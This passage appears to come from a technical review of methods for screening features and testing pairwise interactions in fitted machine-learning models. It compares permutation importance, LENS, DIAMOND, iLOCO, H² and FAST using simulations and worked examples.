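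Masking can occur even when the model has learned the interaction. In the worked example, the model matches f = 3x₁ + 3x₂ + 3x₃ + 2x₄x₅ exactly, but x₄ and x₅ still rank last in permutation importance. Several researchers have therefore tried ranking features by other measures.

### A feature's effect alone and in context

Oh tests a two-stage screen directly, using a ranking designed to respond only to interactions. The method explains one prediction at a time. It takes the row to be explained, x, and a background row, z, drawn at random from the training data, and runs the model on four inputs:

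- x itself
- x with feature i replaced by its value in z
- z with feature i replaced by its value in x
- z itself

Two differences between these outputs measure what feature i does:

b = output for x − output for x with feature i from z

a = output for z with feature i from x − output for z

The effect in context, b, is the difference the feature makes when the rest of the row also comes from x. The effect alone, a, is the difference it makes when the rest comes from a background row unrelated to x. If the feature doesn't interact with any other, these are equal, so d = b − a is zero. Oh repeats the calculation with many background rows and ranks the features by the mean of |d|. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative differences from cancelling. For example, if the model computes x₁x₂ and both features average zero, the signed mean of d is zero for any row x with x₁ = 0, even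 though d is rarely zero for a single background row.

In the worked example, d is always zero for x₁, x₂ and x₃, however large their coefficients. For x₄ and x₅, d is 2(x₄ − z₄)(x₅ − z₅), which is 8 or −8 for a quarter of background rows and zero for the rest, so the mean of |d| is 2. The two interacting features therefore rank first, and a cutoff of two is enough to find the pair, which permutation importance misses even with a cutoff of three.

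Oh warns that fitted tree ensembles predict in steps, so a single background row can give a non-zero d even for a feature that acts additively. These errors could cancel in a signed average, but they accumulate in an average of absolute values, so every feature the model uses may get a non-zero score.

The ranking also takes more computation than permutation importance if the aim is to describe the whole model. Each row explained requires about three predictions per feature for each background row. With fifty features and 100 background rows, explaining 3,000 rows would take about 45 million predictions, ten times as many as permutation importance with thirty shuffles. An analyst could reduce this by explaining only a sample of the rows.

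### The either-or example

The effect in context is not enough to explain a single prediction. For example, suppose the output is 1 if x₁ or x₂ is on, and 0 if both are off. In a row where both are on, replacing either feature changes nothing because the other is still on, so b = 0 for each. A ranking by b would discard both features, although nothing else affects the output. Against a background row with both features off, switching on either feature raises the output from 0 to 1, so a = 1 and d = −1 for each, and a ranking by |d| keeps both.

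This objection applies much less to permutation importance, which averages over a whole table. If each feature is independently on in half the rows, shuffling x₁ flips it in half of them, and the output changes in those where x₂ is off. The squared error rises by 0.25. Shuffling x₂ has the same effect, so an ordinary ranking would detect both features. If each feature were on in 99% of rows, an ordinary ranking would work poorly, as it does with the two rarely prescribed drugs. The ranking by |d| would also work poorly, since hardly any background rows would have both features off.

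*Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) recommends keeping a feature's permutation importance for each row and averaging it separately for different values of another feature, rather than over all rows at once. This needs no further model runs. In the either-or example, x₁ has an importance of 0.5 where x₂ is off and zero where x₂ is on. Such a difference is a reason to test the pair for an interaction.

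### Five pairs among up to 200 features

For the main test of the screen, Oh simulated data with five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 features. The screen kept the twelve features with the highest mean |d|, and Oh then tested all 66 pairs among them. The pair statistic used the same subtraction as the joint permutation contrast, but with changes in one prediction instead of increases in error.

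All ten interacting features ranked in the top twelve at every table size. The results below also include TreeSHAP-IQ, which computes exact interaction values for tree models by averaging over many combinations of the other features. Recall is the share of the five true pairs that appear among the five highest-scoring pairs, and times are for explaining one prediction.

| Features | Recall, every pair | Recall, top 12 only | Recall, TreeSHAP-IQ | Seconds, every pair | Seconds, top 12 only | Seconds, TreeSHAP-IQ |
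|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 10.4 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 41.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 100 | not run | 0.76 | 0.84 | not run | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| 200 | not run | 0.61 | 0.74 | not run | 14.9 | 17.0 |

Screening did not reduce recall in any setting where Oh ran the full search, and at 50 features it cut the time by 90%. Every interacting feature passed the screen, so all the missed pairs were missed by the pair test. The drop in recall at 200 features was probably due more to the models than to the screen, because recall fell about as much with TreeSHAP-IQ, which did not screen.

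The test was easy in some respects. It covered only random forests and XGBoost, with three random seeds and five predictions for each. The cutoff of twelve was just above the true number of interacting features, which an analyst would not normally know, and it removed nothing when there were only ten features. Because Oh did not try ranking features by ordinary permutation importance, the results show that a screen can work but not that ranking by |d| works better.

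The screen was also not clearly the best way to save time. TreeSHAP-IQ was more accurate at every size and faster up to 100 features. k-SII, an estimate of similar interaction values that works for any model, took 2.4 seconds at 50 features and found 79% of the pairs. The screen makes Oh's own pair test practical, but someone with a tree model could use TreeSHAP-IQ instead.

### The smaller benchmark with a neural network

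Oh included a neural network in a smaller benchmark, which had eight features and no screening. The models trained on 3,000 rows from formulas such as x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, with a little noise. When k pairs truly interacted, the share of true pairs among the top k for a single prediction averaged 86% for the neural network, 89% for the forest and 91% for XGBoost. For k-SII, the averages were 94% to 95%. After averaging the scores over 20 predictions, both methods ranked the true pairs first in every scenario for every model, while H² did so only for the forest. It therefore makes sense to average over many predictions before ranking the pairs when searching for interactions in a whole model.

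Simulations with these formulas could not have shown whether |d| is a better ranking than permutation importance. The features are uniform between 0 and 1, so a product such as 5x₃x₄ also gives both features strong main effects. A model that had learned the formula above exactly would give x₃ and x₄ permutation importances of 1.39 each, against 0.17 each for x₁ and x₂. Even in the scenario where x₁ and x₂ have a pure interaction, they would score 0.5 each and the only other relevant feature 0.04. By the same calculation, permutation importance ranks the interacting features first in every scenario with independent features. A useful comparison would need additive features strong enough to rank above the interacting pair.

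In one scenario, x₁ and x₃ were correlated at 0.8, and Oh tried drawing replacement values from similar rows to avoid unrealistic combinations. This made the method less accurate, with 79% of top-ranked pairs correct for the forest and 84% for XGBoost. In a separate test, one feature was a near-copy of another. The models relied mainly on one of the two, and the method labelled the other inactive in 72% of XGBoost's predictions. A ranking by |d| can therefore discard a near-copy, just as a permutation ranking can.

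Finding an interaction also does not show what kind it is. When each feature is on half the time, the interaction value is −0.25 for a function that requires at least one of two features, evaluated with both on, because the features substitute for each other. It is also −0.25 for a function that requires both features, evaluated with only one on, because the missing feature blocks the one that is present. Oh distinguished the two kinds by also measuring how much the remaining features achieve without feature i, and labelled about three-quarters of each kind correctly. Rules based only on the interaction value and feature i's own effect labelled none of these cases correctly.

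### Screening by how much slopes vary

Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-ANOVA*, use a screen to copy a trained model into a readable one. The copy adds up many small neural networks, one for each feature and one for each interaction that the screen keeps. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate each feature's total effect on the model's predictions and drop features below a threshold. With independent features, this ranks them in the same order as the average squared change in the prediction after shuffling.
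2. For each remaining feature, estimate the slope of the prediction by moving the feature slightly up and down, and measure how much the slope varies when the other features change. If it hardly varies, keep the feature's main effect but leave the feature out of all interactions.
3. Pair the features that pass. To look for three-way interactions, measure how much each pair's joint slope (the rate at which one feature's slope changes with the other) varies with the remaining features, and consider a triple only if all three of its pairs pass.
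4. Train the copy to reproduce the original model's predictions using only the terms that remain.

In the worked example, the slope of x₁ is 3 everywhere, so its score is zero. The slope of x₄ is 2x₅, which has a variance of 4, and x₅ has the same score as x₄. Only x₄ and x₅ pass the screen, so main effects cannot mask the pair at this stage. The same is true when screening with |d|.

The score identifies which features interact, but not which features they interact with. If a model contains the terms x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, all four features pass the screen and form six pairs, four of which do not interact. Choi and colleagues therefore rank the pairs afterwards by the variance of their terms in the copy.

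They prove that the exact score is zero only if the feature, or set of features, is part of no larger interaction. They also prove that, under strong assumptions, the estimated scores approach those of the true function as the amount of data grows. The true function must have bounded derivatives up to one order more than the number of features, which rules out sudden jumps. The model's largest error anywhere in the input space must also shrink towards zero. A low average error is not enough, because the model could still be badly wrong in a region with few data. The guarantee concerns the true function, so it does not cover how well the screen finds interactions that the model has learned from noise.

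The threshold for slopes means that strong interactions can still mask weaker ones, even though main effects cannot. By default, a feature passes only if its score is more than 10% of the highest score. If the worked example also contained 10x₁x₂, x₁ and x₂ would score 100 and the threshold would be 10. The screen would then discard x₄ and x₅, which score 4.

Choi and colleagues tested the ranking of feature pairs on the same ten functions as Gao and Sun, using a neural network trained on 10,000 rows without noise. They measured AUC, the chance that a random interacting pair ranks above a random non-interacting one. Meta-ANOVA averaged 0.922. Two methods that extract interactions from a neural network's weights averaged 0.951 and 0.957, and two tree-based methods averaged 0.764 and 0.870. Meta-ANOVA ranked the pairs perfectly for five functions but scored only about 0.75 on two others.

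This may be partly because many labelled pairs in these functions barely affect the output, as Gao and Sun found. In one of the two functions, nine of the fourteen labelled pairs interact only through the term 1/(1 + (x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈)²), where the squared product averages about 0.004. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the two weight-based methods scored about 0.88 on the same function.

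The functions have only ten features, so they hardly test whether the screen saves time. Choi and colleagues therefore added irrelevant features to one of them. Going from 50 to 300 features increased the screening time by a factor of 21. Linear growth would have increased it by a factor of six, although they describe the growth as linear. Each slope score also takes about 2n² predictions for a table of n rows. Scoring fifty features with all the rows of a 3,000-row table therefore takes about 900 million predictions, more than the 530 million that Gao and Sun's procedure needs to rank all 1,225 pairs.

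The time savings are clearer in training the readable copy. On a credit dataset with 61 columns, screening and then training a copy with interactions up to pairs took 204 seconds, compared with 2,361 seconds for a copy with all 1,830 pairs. The number of pairs kept depended heavily on the threshold, falling from 136 at 10% of the highest score to 21 at 20% and 3 at 30%. Choi and colleagues report that screening made little difference to accuracy, but their comparison on these data used only four features, which form six pairs.

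### Testing each feature alone first

Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Computationally Efficient Feature Significance and Importance for Machine Learning Models*, start from the effect that Oh calls standalone. They set every feature to zero, its average after standardising, then restore one feature and check whether the model's error falls. They call the feature significant if the error falls by more than a small margin, which allows for overfitting, in clearly more than half the test rows. The test requires no retraining.

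This first stage cannot detect a feature that acts only through a product. In a model that computes 1 + x₁x₂ + 2x₃, restoring x₁ while x₂ is still zero does not change the output, so only x₃ passes. Horel and Giesecke therefore keep the features that failed, which the usual second stage would discard. If the full model predicts better than the significant features alone, they pair each failed feature with every other feature and test whether restoring it then improves the prediction.

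They tried it on a neural network trained on 100,000 rows from the formula

y = 3 + 4x₁ + x₁x₂ + 3x₃² + 2x₄x₅ + noise,

with two further features that had no effect. Only x₁ and x₃ passed the first stage, and the second stage correctly found the pairs x₁x₂ and x₄x₅. Repeating the experiment 100 times showed that the margin matters. A margin of 1% of the baseline error worked well for single features, but detecting the interactions called for a margin of about 0.1%.

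The first stage ruled out only one of the 21 possible pairs, x₁ with x₃, because five of the seven features failed it and each of those had to be tested with every other feature. An ordinary permutation ranking would have done better. In a model that had learned the formula exactly, the importances would be 36 for x₃, 34 for x₁, 8 for x₄ and x₅, 2 for x₂ and zero for the others. Keeping only the five features that score above zero leaves ten pairs to test, including both real interactions.

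For larger neural networks, Horel and Giesecke suggest using the weights to choose each feature's candidate interaction partners. If two features both have large weights into the same first-layer units, the network can easily combine them. Each pair's score is the product of the two features' absolute weights into a unit, summed over all first-layer units. The analyst then tests only the few highest-scoring partners of each feature. In the simulation, the score correctly ranked x₁ as the most likely partner of x₂ and matched x₄ with x₅. The score is only a guide, because two features can share a unit without interacting, or first combine in a later layer.

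The procedure is also narrower than an interaction screen. It searches for features that matter only in combination, so by default it never tests two features that are both significant alone. On data about 30,000 credit-card holders, 24 of 75 variables passed the first stage and the second stage found nothing more. The network could still have had interactions among those 24 variables, because the procedure did not test the 276 pairs they form.

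Linear scores also miss products of features. *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (2026) describes a two-stage method for experiments with many possible causes. The method normally ranks the causes by their coefficients in a linear model. In a simulation with 80 possible causes and mostly interaction effects, this ranking made the first stage end too early. Replacing it with other scores helped, but the best of the four alternatives still missed 52% of the real causes, and Gini importance from a random forest missed 60%.

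*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025) tests each feature in context by replacing its value in each row with a typical one, leaving the rest of the row unchanged, and checking whether the model predicts worse. In a simulation with 19 features, seven of which had no effect, the test found all twelve relevant features in each of ten runs and never flagged an irrelevant one. These twelve included x₂, x₄ and x₅, which entered the formula only through the products x₁x₂ and x₄x₅. A competing test based on conditional shuffling also found all twelve, but at the 5% level it flagged irrelevant features in 11 of 70 cases.

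The conditions were very favourable, with a million rows for fitting the neural network, half a million test rows and an R² above 99%. Used as a first stage, the test would reduce the 171 pairs among 19 features to 66, of which two interact. It would not rank the interacting features above the additive ones, because an effect in context includes the main effect. Both tests use the median across rows. If a model has learned a formula exactly and a feature changes the prediction in only 40% of rows, the feature's median effect is zero and it fails both tests, however large its effect is in those rows.

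### Unstable rankings in boosted trees

In *A Comparison of Modeling Preprocessing Techniques*, Johnson, Liu and colleagues (2023) advise against selecting features by permutation importance. They compared several selection methods for XGBoost classifiers on three kinds of simulated data and on loans from the company Lending Club. They required nearly all the methods to keep the same number of features. Models trained on the features chosen by permutation importance had the most variable performance on the loan data and on simulated data with what the paper calls local interactions. On those simulated data, permutation importance also gave a noise variable a high average rank.

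"Local interaction" has a different meaning here, so this result is less direct evidence against the screen than it looks. Most of the terms in that formula involve a single feature whose effect starts or stops at a threshold. For example, one term is proportional to |x₁| when |x₁| is below 2 and is zero otherwise, which makes it a main effect. Only one kind of term, the larger of 1 and x₆ + x₇, combines two features. Johnson and colleagues did not see the instability in another simulated dataset that contained many real interactions, including x₁x₂ and |x₁x₂x₃|. Their results therefore suggest that permutation importance can be unreliable when effects have sharp jumps, not that interactions make it unreliable.

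The noise variable's high rank may have a simpler cause. Johnson and colleagues describe fitting a model to the entire dataset, scoring it, and then shuffling each feature to see how far the score falls. If they shuffled the training rows instead of held-out ones, memorised noise could have raised the variable's measured importance.

They recommend XGBoost's gain instead, which measures the improvement from the splits that use a feature. Gain gave the most consistent results in their comparison, but it can fail badly on a pure interaction. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) reports training XGBoost on an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of two binary features, x₁ and x₂, is on. Both features are equally necessary, yet one received a gain importance of 1 and the other 0. When a tree splits on x₁ first, the fit doesn't improve until it splits on x₂, so x₂ gets all the credit.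 A screen based on gain would discard x₁ and never test the pair. Shuffling either feature in the same model would raise the squared error by 0.5, so permutation importance would keep both.

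## Simulations of the pairwise test: missed pairs and false pairs

Even when the screen keeps both features of an interacting pair, the pair test may miss their interaction, as Oh's often did, or report interactions that do not exist. Gao and Sun compared their procedure, LENS, with several other pair tests on data with known interactions. None of the methods screened features by importance first, so each had to examine every pair.

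### Scoring pairs by size or by share

LENS scores a pair by how far the model's joint partial dependence on the two features departs from additivity, averaging the squared departures over a grid of values. H² divides the same kind of quantity by the pair's total joint variation, main effects included. Gao and Sun computed both scores on the same XGBoost models for twelve known functions, with 10,000 rows and 32 random seeds each. The undivided score put 88% of the real pairs in its top 15, while H² put 48% there.

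Because H² doesn't measure the size of an interaction, a negligible one can outrank a strong one. Gao and Sun give an extreme example with four independent features that are each +1 or −1. The true function is 10x₁ + x₁x₂, and the model has learned it exactly except for a spurious term εx₃x₄. However small ε is, H² is 1 for the spurious pair and 1/101 for the real one. The spurious pair scores 1 because x₃ and x₄ have no main effects. The undivided score is 1 for the real pair and ε² for the spurious one.

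Fitted models contain many faint pairs of this kind. In one run with 30 features, the ten real pairs had the ten highest undivided scores out of 435, but only five of them were in the top 15 by H². The other ten places went to pairs of irrelevant features, whose undivided scores were at least about ten thousand times smaller than that of the weakest real pair. Across 96 runs, H² reversed only 7.5% of the comparisons between a real and a false pair that the undivided score got right. But with 435 pairs, that is enough to rank about 30 false pairs above a real one on average, which more than fills a top 15.

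The problem may be worse for neural networks. In Oh's benchmark with eight features, H² ranked the real pairs first for the random forest. Among the k highest-ranked pairs, where k is the number of pairs that truly interacted, only 54% were real for XGBoost and 15% for the neural network. Picking pairs at random would give about 6%. H² made no mistakes on the true functions, so the errors came from applying it to fitted models. A likely reason is that a network gives irrelevant features slight effects, which are rarely exactly additive.

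The undivided statistic in hstats avoids the division, but some weaknesses remain. Lou, Caruana and colleagues warn in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* that methods based on partial dependence can find spurious interactions where data are sparse. The undivided statistic also misses pure three-way interactions.

### How LENS decides which pairs to keep

A ranking doesn't show where the real interactions end, so LENS checks which patterns recur in a second model of the same kind:

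1. Split the rows into three parts and train the first model on one of them.
2. For every pair, compute the first model's table of departures from additivity. Use these tables to set the minimum strength that the second model must reproduce.
3. Train the second model on the second part. Compute its tables as well, taking the values of the other features from the third part, which neither model has seen.
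4. Multiply the two tables cell by cell, average the products, and divide by the average square of the first table. This replication ratio is 1 if the second model has the same pattern at the same strength, and 0 if it has none of it.
5. Keep the pairs whose reproduced strength is significantly above the minimum, after one correction for testing all the pairs.

In the five-feature example, if the first model has learned 2x₄x₅ and the second 1.8x₄x₅, the replication ratio is 0.9 and the reproduced strength is 1.8. If both models have also fitted noise in x₁ and x₂, the first as 0.3x₁x₂ and the second as −0.2x₁x₂, the replication ratio for that pair is −0.67, so the pair fails even though both models contain an interaction between x₁ and x₂.

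The minimum strength is the largest of three amounts: a quarter of the pair's own strength in the first model, a quarter of the typical strength across all pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions. For x₄ and x₅ these are 0.5, 0.16 and 0.11, so the pair's strength in the second model has to be significantly greater than 0.5.

The 2% floor is necessary because two models can have the same error. Suppose the true function is ax₁ + bx₂, with both features +1 or −1, and a small tree splits on x₁ first and then on x₂ only where x₁ is +1. The tree's predictions contain the term (b/2)x₁x₂. If a tree trained on different rows makes the same splits, its predictions will contain the term too, so the pattern replicates. When Gao and Sun removed the floor, the test listed an average of 403 pairs for neural networks trained on 50 features without any interactions. The median reproduced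 strength of the patterns behind such false pairs was 0.16% of the spread of the predictions.

The second model is just as necessary. With the floor but no second model, the list contained about three false pairs in every XGBoost run on data without interactions. Requiring each model to clear the floor separately, without comparing their patterns, still gave false pairs in every run. Both models had fitted noise to many pairs, and only comparing the patterns could show that the noise differed between them.

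### How the other methods decide

*Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents DIAMOND, a method that adds an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff, to the table. The knockoffs have the same correlations as the originals but carry no extra information about the outcome. DIAMOND trains one model on the originals and knockoffs and scores all the pairs. A pair that includes a knockoff cannot be a real interaction, so the number of these pairs above a cutoff indicates how many false pairs to expect among the originals. The analyst chooses an acceptable average share of false pairs, and DIAMOND sets the cutoff to match.

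This works only if the knockoff pairs score about as highly as false pairs of original features. Ordinary interaction scores don't meet this condition because they also reflect main effects, which knockoffs lack. DIAMOND therefore removes the main effects from the scores first. Chen and colleagues tested it on ten standard functions with 30 features and 20,000 rows. It kept the average share of false pairs within the 20% target for every kind of model they tried, even when they made crude knockoffs by shuffling each column. The share exceeded the target when they left out the step that removes main effects. It also did so with two alternative methods that computed a permutation p-value for each pair and applied standard corrections.

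*iLOCO* (Little, Zheng and Allen, 2025) uses the same subtraction as the joint permutation contrast, but it deletes features and retrains the model instead of shuffling them. For each pair, one version compares four models: one with all the features, two that each leave out one member of the pair, and one that leaves out both. It trains them on half of the rows, does the subtraction for every row in the other half, and calculates a confidence interval for the average. A faster version trains thousands of small models on random subsets of the rows and features, known as minipatches. To delete a feature, it averages the predictions of the models trained without it, so no pair needs further training.

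In one of Little and colleagues' simulations, the outcome contained x₁x₂x₃ but no separate x₁x₂ term. The version with four models still ranked x₁ and x₂ as the strongest pair about a quarter of the time. They suggest that splitting the data made its scores unstable. Another possible reason is that a three-way term raises the contrast equally for all three of its pairs, so each might come first about a third of the time. The minipatch version almost never ranked this pair first, which fits the second explanation, because each small model had only two of the ten features and so could not learn a three-way interaction.

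FAST, the method of Lou and colleagues, searches the data directly, without a black-box model. It fits an additive model and looks for feature pairs that explain the residuals. For each pair, it splits each feature at one value to divide the rows into four groups, predicts the average residual in each group, and records how much the best choice of splits reduces the error. Gao and Sun then added the top pairs to the additive model, choosing the number of pairs, up to 20, that gave the lowest error on validation data.

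They also tested H² with Friedman and Popescu's artificial data, retraining the model 100 times on outcomes without interactions.

### Results on data with known interactions

Gao and Sun compared the methods on 20,000 rows with 50 independent, normally distributed features. One of their designs, which they call sparse, has three pure interactions and three main effects:

y = 1.5x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 0.75x₅x₆ + sin x₇ + 0.5x₈² + 0.5x₉ + noise.

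A second design drops the three products, which makes it additive. The simulations also use the ten standard functions, with 30 features. The table shows averages over 20 random seeds.

| Method and model | Additive: runs with a false pair | Sparse: false share of list | Sparse: real pairs found | Ten functions: false share of list | Ten functions: real pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, XGBoost | 10% | 1% | 100% | 0% | 62% |
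| LENS, neural network | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 66% |
| DIAMOND, XGBoost | 90% | 18% | 93% | 7% | 31% |
| DIAMOND, neural network | 65% | 14% | 93% | 10% | 29% |
| H² with 100 refits, XGBoost | 100% | 96% | 100% | 72% | 96% |
| iLOCO with four models, XGBoost | 45% | 98% | 100% | 67% | 60% |
| iLOCO with minipatches, trees | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 30% |
| FAST | 30% | 85% | 100% | 51% | 90% |

In the sparse design, most of the rival methods found the three interactions but also returned many false pairs. On average, H² listed 74 pairs and iLOCO with four models listed 399. Gao and Sun explain that iLOCO's contrast for a pair of irrelevant features is a difference between four separately trained models, which is never exactly zero. Its confidence interval allows for variation between test rows but not between training runs, so with thousands of rows even a trivial difference becomes statistically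 significant. In the minipatch version, leaving out the models trained on one feature also changes how often each of the other features appears in the remaining models, which can produce a non-zero contrast even when the true function is additive.

FAST kept the maximum of 20 pairs in every run on the sparse design. In 83% of its false pairs, one feature had a main effect. The additive part of the model had not fully captured that effect, and the pair term helped fit the rest.

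The additive design has no interactions, so any pair reported there is false. DIAMOND's average share of false pairs on this design was 90% with XGBoost, which looks inconsistent with its 20% target. In 96% of the false pairs, both features had main effects. The fitted model had attributed a little of the curved effects of x₇ and x₈ to an interaction between them. Knockoffs have no effects to misattribute, so they could not reveal this error. On the ten functions, DIAMOND's share of false pairs was well below its target, as Chen and colleagues had found. All ten contain interactions, so that benchmark could not have revealed the problem.

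Many of the real pairs that LENS missed in the ten functions fell below its floor. Of the real pairs that move predictions by at least 2% of their spread, LENS found 91% with XGBoost, while DIAMOND found 45–47% and missed a third of even the strongest pairs. This comparison favours LENS because its floor is also 2%, but LENS still found about twice as many pairs as DIAMOND with a standard of 1% (76–81% against 38%). H² and FAST found every pair above 2%, but at least half of the pairs they listed were false.

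Gao and Sun designed the additive and sparse data and chose the floor using trial runs, so LENS may do less well on other problems. Its results also depend heavily on that floor. Lowering it to 1% produced false pairs in a third of the additive runs with XGBoost and in 45% of those with a neural network. Raising it to 5% meant that LENS with XGBoost found 64% of the pairs above 2%, down from 91%. By contrast, changing the significance level from 1% to 20% did not change any of the lists on the simulated data. Analysts who use LENS should therefore take the most care in deciding how large an interaction must be to matter in practice.

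### Correlated copies

Correlated features make it harder to say which pairs are false. In another design, the only interaction was x₁x₂, and the table also contained a noisy copy of each feature, correlated with the original at 0.9. A model can fit part of the interaction with x₁ and the copy of x₂, or with x₂ and the copy of x₁. With XGBoost and 50 features, LENS reported the real pair and both substitutes in 19 of 20 runs, so two of the three reported pairs were false when judged against the generating function. With a neural network, it reported only the real pair in 56 of 60 runs across three table sizes.

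The substitutes do interact in the XGBoost models, at about a seventh of the strength of the real pair, and both models learn them. Reporting them is therefore correct if the goal is to find out what the model does. Raising the floor to 10% of the spread of the predictions removed most of them, but LENS then lost 84% of the pairs above 2% in the ten functions. The other methods also handled the copies poorly. DIAMOND missed the real pair in 45% of runs with XGBoost and 80% with a neural network. Almost every pair that H² and both versions of iLOCO reported was false.

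Correlation also affects results on data without interactions. When Gao and Sun added copies to an additive design with 50 features, DIAMOND reported a false pair in 90% of runs, whether the model was XGBoost or a neural network. LENS did so in 5% of runs with XGBoost and 15% with a neural network.

### Testing one feature against all the others

*Interaction Difference Hypothesis Test for Prediction Models* (Welchowski and Edelmann, 2024) proposes a test that needs only one fitted model, but Gao and Sun did not include it in their comparison. The test uses partial dependence to build a version of the model in which a chosen feature has no interactions, then compares the variance of that version's predictions with the variance of the original model's. If the feature does not interact with any other, the two variances are equal. Their difference can be written as an average over test rows,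 so dividing it by its standard error gives a test statistic and hence a p-value.

In the five-feature example, the predictions have a variance of 31. Removing the interactions of x₄ leaves 3x₁ + 3x₂ + 3x₃, which has a variance of 27. With 1,000 test rows, the difference of 4 is about six standard errors from zero, so the test would easily detect that x₄ interacts. The difference for x₁ is exactly zero.

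Main effects make this difference harder to detect, although they do not change its size. If the three main effects were ten times as strong, the difference of 4 would be only 0.6 standard errors. Features that mask an interaction in an importance ranking could therefore also cause this test to miss it. In Welchowski and Edelmann's simulations with one interaction and 1,000 rows, the statistic similarly moved towards zero as they added features with main effects. With about 30 mildly correlated features, it was negative in a quarter of runs.

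In simulations with five features and 100 to 300 rows, the test's false-positive rate stayed at the intended 5%. The test detected real interactions about 80% of the time with up to 200 rows when the features had little or no correlation, and less often when correlation was stronger. These simulations used linear models that already contained the right terms. A boosted tree or neural network also contains weak interactions that it fitted by mistake, and given enough rows, a test of whether an interaction is exactly zero will detect those too. The mathematical guarantee requires these fitting errors to shrink quickly, for example because the training set is much larger than the test set.

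When applied to one feature, the test does not identify which other feature it interacts with. It could therefore serve as the first stage of a screen, with 50 tests for 50 features, and is more suited to that than to replacing the pair test. Welchowski and Edelmann also describe a variant that compares squared errors to test whether a feature's interactions improve the model's predictions.

### What an importance cutoff would change

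Gao and Sun did not combine these tests with an importance screen, so we have to infer the effect of a cutoff from which features formed the false pairs. When they ranked pairs on the twelve functions, 88% of the false pairs in H²'s top 15 joined two irrelevant features. Irrelevant features have a permutation importance of about zero on held-out rows, so even a low cutoff should remove most of these pairs.

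In the sparse design, a model that had learned the formula exactly would have importances of 4.5 for x₁ and x₂, 2 for x₃ and x₄, 1.1 for x₅ and x₆, between 0.5 and 1 for the three features with main effects, and zero for the other 41. Screening on these importances could keep just the nine relevant features, which would leave 36 pairs, including all three interactions. Because 83% of H²'s false pairs joined two irrelevant features, screening would remove at least that share and shorten H²'s list from 74 pairs to 15 or fewer.

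Gao and Sun also ran the sparse design with only ten features. Nine of them were relevant, so the set resembles what an almost perfect screen would leave.

| Method | Pairs listed, 10 features | False share | Pairs listed, 50 features | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, XGBoost | 3.0 | 1% | 3.0 | 1% |
| DIAMOND, XGBoost | 2.8 | 3% | 4.0 | 18% |
| H² with 100 refits | 3.5 | 11% | 73.5 | 96% |
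| iLOCO with four models | 15.2 | 76% | 399.1 | 98% |
| FAST | 16.1 | 78% | 20.0 | 85% |

The comparison is only approximate, because these models were trained on ten features, whereas a screen usually tests pairs in a model trained on all fifty. It still suggests that a cutoff would help H² a great deal and FAST much less, since FAST's false pairs mostly involve relevant features.

An importance cutoff on DIAMOND's finished list would remove little on the additive design, because 96% of the false pairs there join features with main effects, which an importance ranking puts at the top. Training DIAMOND on fewer features could help more. In additive runs with XGBoost, it reported a false pair 40% of the time with ten features and 90% with fifty, though 40% is still twice its target. LENS would gain little accuracy, because its floor already excludes almost all the irrelevant pairs.

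Masking could still cause missed pairs. If the three main effects in the sparse design were three times as strong, a screen that kept six features would drop at least one feature from two of the three interacting pairs.

### Ranking and testing on the same rows

A screen can also make the pair test's p-values too small if both stages use the same rows. Suppose a model has learned a term c·x₁x₂ from noise, and neither feature has any other effect. Shuffling x₁, x₂ or both destroys the same useless term, so all three importances are equal, apart from random variation from shuffling. The joint permutation contrast then equals the importance of either feature. On held-out rows, the importances and the contrast average zero, but in any one table they may be somewhat above or below zero.

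Suppose an analyst keeps only features whose importance is at least two standard errors above zero. Few spurious pairs will pass, but any that do will also have a contrast of about two standard errors, so a test on the same rows will tend to report them. On fresh rows, the contrast would average zero again, and such a pair would meet the same criterion only about 2% of the time.

The remedy is to use separate rows for training, ranking and testing, although this leaves fewer rows for each step. In LENS, for instance, each model trains on only a third of the data in the default split. Gao and Sun note that the third part can be much smaller than the other two because it is used only to calculate averages. In simulations of the final test alone, the false discovery rate stayed below 0.7% with as few as 128 evaluation rows, against a target of 5%.

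Using separate rows for screening and testing can also reduce the number of pairs the analyst has to correct for. If one set of rows is used to select ten features and another to test them, the correction need only cover the 45 pairs tested. If the same rows are used for both steps, a safe approach is to correct for all 1,225 pairs among the original fifty features, including those the screen discarded. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so correcting for all the pairs lowers the threshold from 0.0011 to 0.00004. Screening then loses much of its statistical benefit, although it still saves computing time.

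LENS uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the average share of false pairs however the tests depend on one another. That matters here because every test uses the same two models and the same rows. To keep three of m pairs at the 5% level, their p-values must be no higher than

0.05 × 3 / (m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)).

For 1,225 pairs, this is about 0.000016. A test that compares the original model with B refits cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), because the best possible result is that the original scores higher than all of them. Reaching 0.000016 therefore takes about 63,000 refits. With 100 refits, H² kept no pairs in any of the 440 runs. The H² results reported above come from a version that assumed normally distributed scores to obtain smaller p-values, and many of the false pairs passed the test because of that assumption.

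For 45 pairs, the same formula gives about 0.00076, which requires about 1,300 refits. At the seven seconds per refit that Gao and Sun measured, the refits would take two and a half hours instead of five days. A screen could therefore make a refit test practical, as long as the analyst chooses the ten features on separate rows. LENS avoids the trade-off by calculating its p-values from variation between evaluation rows, so two models are enough for any number of pairs.

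## Evidence from models trained on real data

The true pairs in real data are unknown, so researchers cannot count missed and false pairs directly as they can in a simulation. Simon and Tibshirani (2012) faced this problem in *A Permutation Approach to Testing Interactions in Many Dimensions*, which presents a method for finding features whose correlation differs between two classes. They could measure the method's false discovery rate on simulated data, but for real genomic data they had "no gold standard" and pointed instead to the "believable story" in their results.

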